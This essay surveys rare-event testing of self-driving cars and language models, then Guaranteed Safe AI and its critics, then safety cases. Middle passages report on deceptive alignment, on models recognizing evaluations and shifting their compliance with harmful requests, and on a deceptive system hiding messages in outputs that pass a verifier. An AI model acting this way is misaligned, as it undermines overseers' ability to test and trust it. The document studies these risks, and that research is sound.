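Suppose the altered simulator produces a failure in one run out of ten. If all failures have the same weight, that weight is 0.00001, and the tester needs only about 900 runs for the same 10% error. In practice the weights vary, so the tester needs more runs.

Zhao and colleagues applied this to cars that cut in front of an automated vehicle. They took 403,581 lane changes recorded in Ann Arbor, Michigan, selected those in which the gap was closing, and fitted distributions to the speeds, gaps and times to collision. An iterative search called the cross-entropy method then found how far to shift the distributions toward more dangerous lane changes. The accelerated simulation needed 4,020 miles to estimate the crash rate to within 20% at 80% confidence, compared with 47.1 million miles of ordinary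 driving.

Much of that saving comes from simulating only the lane changes and leaving out the uneventful miles between them, rather than from the statistics. For near misses, the total distance fell by a factor of about 2,800, but the number of simulated lane changes fell only from 5,900 to 364, a factor of 16. This statistical gain is greater for rarer events.

A badly chosen alteration can also make a system look safer than it is. Suppose a car can crash in two ways, each with a probability of one in a million, and the altered simulator produces many crashes of one kind and almost none of the other. The estimate will settle near one in a million, half the true rate, with a small estimated error. Arief, Bai and colleagues, including Zhao, warn in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) that standard checks may not reveal such underestimates.

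Their method first trains a neural network to mark out a region containing all the failures, then estimates the probability of that region, which gives an upper bound on the failure rate. If the network is poor, the bound is too high, but it is still a valid upper bound. The guarantee requires, roughly, that if some conditions cause a failure, more extreme ones do too. It also requires the tester to know how often each situation occurs in reality.

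Another of the lab's projects, *SafeBench* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2022), compares driving programs on hard cases. The researchers generated 3,140 simulated driving scenarios and kept the 2,352 in which at least two of four driving programs crashed. The program with the best overall score in ordinary traffic, 0.833, had the worst score on these scenarios, 0.497. The program that did best on them, scoring 0.622, had ranked third in ordinary traffic. This is good evidence that ordinary driving tests can rank systems misleadingly. The scores do not measure how often any of these programs would crash on a real road, because the researchers selected the scenarios for difficulty and did not weight them by how often they occur.

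### Rare replies from language models

Language-model research now uses the same statistical methods. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) justifies them on the grounds that when a billion people run agents, even a one-in-a-billion failure can happen many times.

Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to several models trained to refuse them. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once. When it answered each one 10,000 times, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. A standard test with one answer per request would have missed most of those requests.

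To estimate such probabilities efficiently, Angell and colleagues made an altered version of each model that misbehaves more often, sampled its answers and weighted them to correct for the alteration. They chose the alteration with the cross-entropy method, as Zhao and colleagues had done for lane changes. The estimates matched those from plain sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

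In one respect, the method suits language models better than cars. A vehicle tester has to infer from data how often each kind of lane change occurs. A language model computes a probability for every piece of text it might produce next, so a tester with access to those probabilities can calculate the weight of any answer exactly. Knowing which requests people will send is much harder. An automatic judge also decides which answers count as harmful, so its mistakes carry over into the estimate.

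Researchers are still working out the basic tools, and in February 2026 *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* described the field as "still in its infancy". *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) studied small models with artificial inputs. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid building an altered model by devoting more of their samples to half-written answers that seem to be heading toward a failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers how to score the estimates, for probabilities as low as one in a billion.

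### When a system can recognize the test

All these estimates assume that a system behaves the same way in a given situation whether it is being tested or used. The weights correct for how often a situation occurs, but not for a system that acts differently when tested. Suppose a system fails once in 1,000 real uses but never in a test that it recognizes. Three million such tests would produce no failures and give an upper bound of one in a million on the failure rate, which is 1,000 times lower than the true rate.

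In deceptive alignment, a system's goals differ from those its designers intended, but it behaves well during tests because it recognizes that it is being tested. This is harder to detect than goal misgeneralization. A mouse that has learned to seek the corner instead of the cheese does so whether or not it is being tested, so a tester can find the fault by moving the cheese. A deceptively aligned mouse would go to the cheese during the test, and the tester would miss the fault.

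Goals are hard to measure, so researchers have mostly measured evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognizing a test, saying so, and acting on it. By 2025, Needham and colleagues had found that leading models could tell transcripts of tests from those of real use much better than chance. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites a finding that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 could often recognize alignment tests and identify their purpose.

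How often a model mentions being tested is a poor guide to how often it can recognize a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK's AI Security Institute on two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. From the first to the second, the rate at which the models identified tests when asked afterwards rose from 12.5% to 45.5%, while the rate at which they mentioned being tested unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

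*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports a similar gap in six models with downloadable weights. In every model, a simple measurement of internal activity separated test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no awareness of being tested, and the internal signal hardly predicted which answers would show it. The test prompts came from a benchmark and the ordinary ones from real conversations, so some of the internal difference may reflect style. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) reports that 11 of 15 models showed awareness in under 5% of their written reasoning in every condition. Given the other two results, these low rates are weak evidence that the models had not recognized the test.

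Recognizing a test can also change how a model behaves. In experiments by Abdelnabi and Salem in 2025, altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed how often it complied with harmful requests. The model may simply have learned in training that tests call for caution, so this does not show that it had a hidden goal. Either way, the effect makes a failure rate measured in tests less reliable. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

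## Where do safety engineers and alignment researchers meet, and how do they describe the gap?

If a system behaves well only when it recognizes a test, more tests of the same kind won't reveal the fault. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives this as one reason to seek a proof of safety, or at least a mathematical bound on the chance of harm. Its seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who have warned that advanced AI could threaten humanity, as well as Ding Zhao. David Dalrymple and Joar Skalse led the writing and Zhao is one of nine contributing authors, so the paper's claims may not all reflect Zhao's own views. It is still the clearest direct link between the lab and research on long-term alignment.

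Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches with three parts. A safety specification states mathematically which effects on the world are acceptable. A world model predicts the effects of anything the AI system does. A verifier uses the world model to check whether the system, or a single output, meets the specification, and produces a proof or a bound that outsiders can inspect. The AI system can remain a black box, because its outputs must pass the verifier's check before they take effect.

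### A self-driving car with a proof

One of the paper's examples is an automated driving system whose specification is a rulebook, a set of rules with an order of priority. A rule can be a cost function of the kind Zhao's lab uses, a limit on a probability, or a logical statement about what must always or never happen. Avoiding pedestrians might rank above staying in lane, so the car may leave its lane to avoid hitting one.

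The world model is a set of driving scenarios that covers the car's other components, other road users' behavior, the road layout, the weather, the time of day, and people's preferences. Experts write some of it, and a program learns the rest from data. The verifier might try to prove that, in these scenarios, the chance of breaking the collision rule on any trip is below a given threshold.

While the car drives, a monitor checks that the model's assumptions still hold. If it starts to snow heavily and none of the scenarios included snow, the monitor hands control to a backup system that has fewer rules and assumes less about the road. The car needs this backup because nobody can safely switch off its controller at speed.

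The paper also includes a simple calculation of how much a guarantee loses when the world model may be wrong. Suppose the verifier has proved that the car obeys its specification for *n* steps, and the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. Then

$$P(\text{the car obeys the specification in reality}) \ge (1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If the car takes ten steps a second and ε is one in 10,000, the guarantee is about 94% for a minute of driving but less than 3% for an hour. A 99% guarantee for an hour would require an ε of about one in 3.6 million. The true chance of staying safe may be much higher, since an error in the model need not cause a crash, but a strong guarantee over a long drive requires a very accurate model.

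Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide. They don't place the lab's methods on these scales, but the methods fit fairly well. A hand-written cost for driving too close to other cars resembles level 3 of 7 for specifications, which covers limited properties that are easy to state formally. For verifiers, ad hoc testing is level 1 of 10, automated searches for failures are levels 4 and 5, and a reliable upper bound on the probability of failure is level 9. The lab's certified method for rare failures is meant to provide such a bound. It relies on knowledge of real-world frequencies, which is in effect a world model.

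### What people specify and what they intend

In their 2022 survey, Xu and colleagues take human preferences as given. Dalrymple and colleagues begin their summary of the case for worry with the difficulty of writing specifications "without leaving a substantial gap between what was specified and what was intended". They also list goal misgeneralization.

They also explain that the gap is hard to close because optimization tends to exploit any flaw in a measure of harm, as with the delivery robot's faulty sensor. Learning the specification from people doesn't fully solve this, because even an infinite amount of most kinds of data would fit many reward functions equally well.

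One of their suggestions is to specify safety for the whole system instead of each part. It is very hard to define mathematically what it means to recognize a pedestrian correctly in a camera image, but much easier to state that the car must not hit one.

A later defense by one of the paper's co-authors, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, goes further and gives up any claim to solve alignment in the ambitious sense of shaping an advanced system's goals. It describes the approach as "safety engineering applied to ASL-4 AI", where ASL-4 is a category from Anthropic's risk scale for systems around human level or above. Engineers would specify which states of the world the system must avoid and contain it accordingly. The proposal is therefore a response to the problem that the survey set aside, but it relies largely on a safety engineer's method, limiting what the system can do.

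### Proofs about models and facts about the world

Critics have mostly attacked the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) cites the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified that bugs in the lander's onboard software would not make it fail. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about 20% of the risk, so the verification did not address the rest. Similarly, Dickson notes that engineers use formal methods to check parts of a self-driving car's software but cannot guarantee that the car won't crash.

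The co-author answers that a model can be vague and still be true. To guarantee that a machine won't overheat, an engineer needs a model that correctly puts its temperature below 50 degrees, but doesn't need the exact temperature. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modeling people in a similar way, by listing everything a person might do and requiring safety in every case. For a car, the safety proof could cover a pedestrian stepping out in any direction at any speed up to a sprint. But this would make the car cautious, and it might barely move on a busy street.

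The two sides also disagree about viruses. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would take a simulation of a whole human body, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. The co-author replies that it is enough to check whether any of the virus's proteins could let it into a human cell, which requires modeling only pairs of proteins on a tiny patch of cell membrane. This check would also block some useful gene therapies. It is a good reply about viruses, but it doesn't cover another route Dickson mentions, using the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell.

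Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whom Dalrymple and colleagues thank for feedback, maintains a software-testing library with around a million users. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that the three-part scheme hasn't solved the problem but has "just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. Critics of constrained reinforcement learning said almost the same thing in 2019. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers spent the time analyzing specific threats.

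The defenders respond that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. That is an advantage, although writing an assumption down doesn't make it more accurate.

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that a neural network with billions of parameters is far too large for verification tools. This is a strong objection to verifying the network itself, but guaranteed safe AI can check the network's outputs instead. That check can be quite small for a driving system. In one design, an advanced controller drives while a simple backup is available, and the verifier only has to confirm that the backup could still keep the car safe if it took over a moment later.

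Suppose the car is traveling at 20 meters per second toward a stopped truck, and the backup can brake at 5 meters per second squared, so it needs 40 meters to stop. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, the car covers 2 meters per step. At 45 meters from the truck, two more steps would leave 41 meters, so the advanced controller may continue. At 43 meters, two more steps would leave only 39, so the backup takes over after one step, with 41 meters left. The car can stop in time even if nobody has proved that the advanced controller drives well, provided the figures for the braking and the truck's position are right.

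A deceptive system might also hide something harmful in an output that passes the check. The co-author's defense proposes requiring a second proof that the output is the only correct answer. The system could then only give that answer or decline, which leaves it no room to hide a message. But few practical tasks have exactly one acceptable answer. The fallback is to limit the system's choice among acceptable answers, which gives weaker protection.

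Even according to the same defense, the approach is unpromising for chatbots, because language is too open a domain for anyone to specify safety formally. It is also unpromising for problems that depend on what particular individuals do, and better suited to power grids and supply chains. These limits exclude much of what alignment researchers worry about in current language models and leave applications closer to the systems that safety engineers already know.

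### The British program in 2026

In a reply under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an advocate of provable safety accepted most of Dickson's specific points but drew a different conclusion. The advocate expected that over the next decade AI would bring much more powerful adversaries and become much more mathematically sophisticated.

Dalrymple began the Safeguarded AI program at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* announced that the program would focus on broader mathematical tools instead of specialized AI systems to use them, because general AI models had improved faster than expected.

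Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 paper, now directs the program, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists Dalrymple as technical adviser. Ammann explains there, in a revised plan from May 2026, that £18 million meant for training specialized models went to the tools instead. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the program now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The program is due to end in late 2027.

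Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because its specifications and world model are simpler than those for driving. An earlier American program showed that formally verified software on real systems, including a helicopter with people aboard, could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers. The proofs took enormous human effort, which AI can now reduce.

As proofs become easier to produce, more depends on the specification and the assumptions, and Ammann says that people need to examine these most carefully. The program funds research on how to learn what affected people want and how to combine their preferences when they conflict. The program also relies on AI models for much of the work, and Ammann lists as an open question whether such models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

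### Arguing that a system is safe

Safety engineers often rely on a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Dalrymple and colleagues want AI developers to produce one with measurable guarantees. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers have since applied it to aircraft, medical systems, tall buildings and cars that use machine learning.

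The main claim in a safety case for a delivery car might be that the car is acceptably safe on certain city streets in daylight. That claim would rest on narrower ones, such as that the car stops for pedestrians, and each would need evidence. An accelerated evaluation could supply a failure rate. To show how far that rate can be trusted, the case would also have to explain why the simulated pedestrians resemble those in this city and what the car does when it gets dark.

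The AI developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to safety cases in their safety policies, and the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024. Its researchers have since published outlines of safety cases, including one for arguing that a model can't carry out dangerous cyberattacks. Feakins and colleagues point out that in this outline a claim of no risk from novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

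Their broader criticism is that "alignment safety cases" mostly defend the decision to release a finished model, essentially on the grounds that testers found nothing badly wrong with it. Aircraft engineers test engines against hazards such as bird strikes, but an engine's safety depends mainly on decisions made throughout its development. A safety case for an AI model should likewise begin before training and continue until the model is retired. It might cover how developers changed the training to limit knowledge useful for biological weapons, or whether a new design would make the model's reasoning harder to monitor.

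Feakins and colleagues apply this to several well-known proposals. Clymer and colleagues confined their early framework for AI safety cases to a fixed period of deployment, though they said others could adapt it to decisions about training. Hilton and colleagues, in a later paper, implied that arguments about an organization's culture matter only for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues suspect the opposite, because the more powerful and opaque a system is, the more its safety may depend on the people running it.

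The criticism applies better to the earlier proposals than to the later ones. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues discussed the whole life of a system, and that Hilton and colleagues briefly covered some steps in development. AI developers also have a practical reason to rely so heavily on tests. An engine designer can calculate how a thicker blade will behave when it hits a bird, but nobody can calculate as reliably how a change in training will affect a model's tendency to deceive. Hilton and colleagues list how far current training encourages deception as an open question.

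Dalrymple and colleagues use bridges to show how better theory can improve safety. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a deeper understanding of engineering later cut failures to less than 0.4% per decade. AI developers don't yet have a comparable theory of training, which makes a life-long safety case harder to write. It also gives them more reason to study hazards during training, when they can still change the model.

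Some alignment researchers doubt that safety cases help at all. Greenblatt has argued that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case requires collecting evidence about risk. They share the underlying fear that a safety case will become a bureaucratic exercise that approves whatever the developer has built, a problem safety engineers call "paper safety".

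### Whose mistake is it?

Alignment researchers also disagree about where constrained reinforcement learning fits. Some regard the constraint as part of the objective in a slightly different form, so that setting a cost limit is mainly a way of specifying what people want. The Lagrangian method gives this view some support because it combines reward and cost into a single score. If this view is right, the lab's work is part of alignment, and its cost functions need the same scrutiny as any other statement of what people want.

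Others start from safe exploration, which aims to avoid mistakes during training. This makes sense for a self-driving car, because its engineers know that a collision is a mistake and can guide the training accordingly. It makes less sense for a very powerful system, because the idea of a mistake depends on an engineer outside the system who judges what it does.

The difference matters most if the system has learned a goal of its own. It will then treat whatever hinders that goal as a mistake, so learning to avoid mistakes makes it more capable without making it safer. A mouse that seeks the corner instead of the cheese will explore to find quicker routes to the corner, but it has no reason to look for evidence that it is seeking the wrong thing.

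Alignment researchers sometimes use car safety as an example of what their own field lacks. A crash test gives a fairly good idea of a real crash, and drivers can find many remaining faults on quiet roads, where the stakes are low. Neither method would work for a system that behaves differently when it can do more harm. In the Future of Life Institute's profile *Andy Zou*, the AI safety researcher places the reliability of self-driving cars among short-term risks, along with factual errors by language models, and separates these from the longer-term risks of systems that match or exceed human intelligence.

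These accounts describe two fields, so applying them to Zhao's lab is an inference. The inference is reasonable for the lab's research on vehicles and robots, where engineers decide what counts as harm, but less so for its recent work on language models. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, has a page titled *Ding Zhao* that lists one publication, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, under the heading "Alignment". This is weak evidence of how alignment researchers see the lab, since a FAR.AI employee co-wrote the paper.
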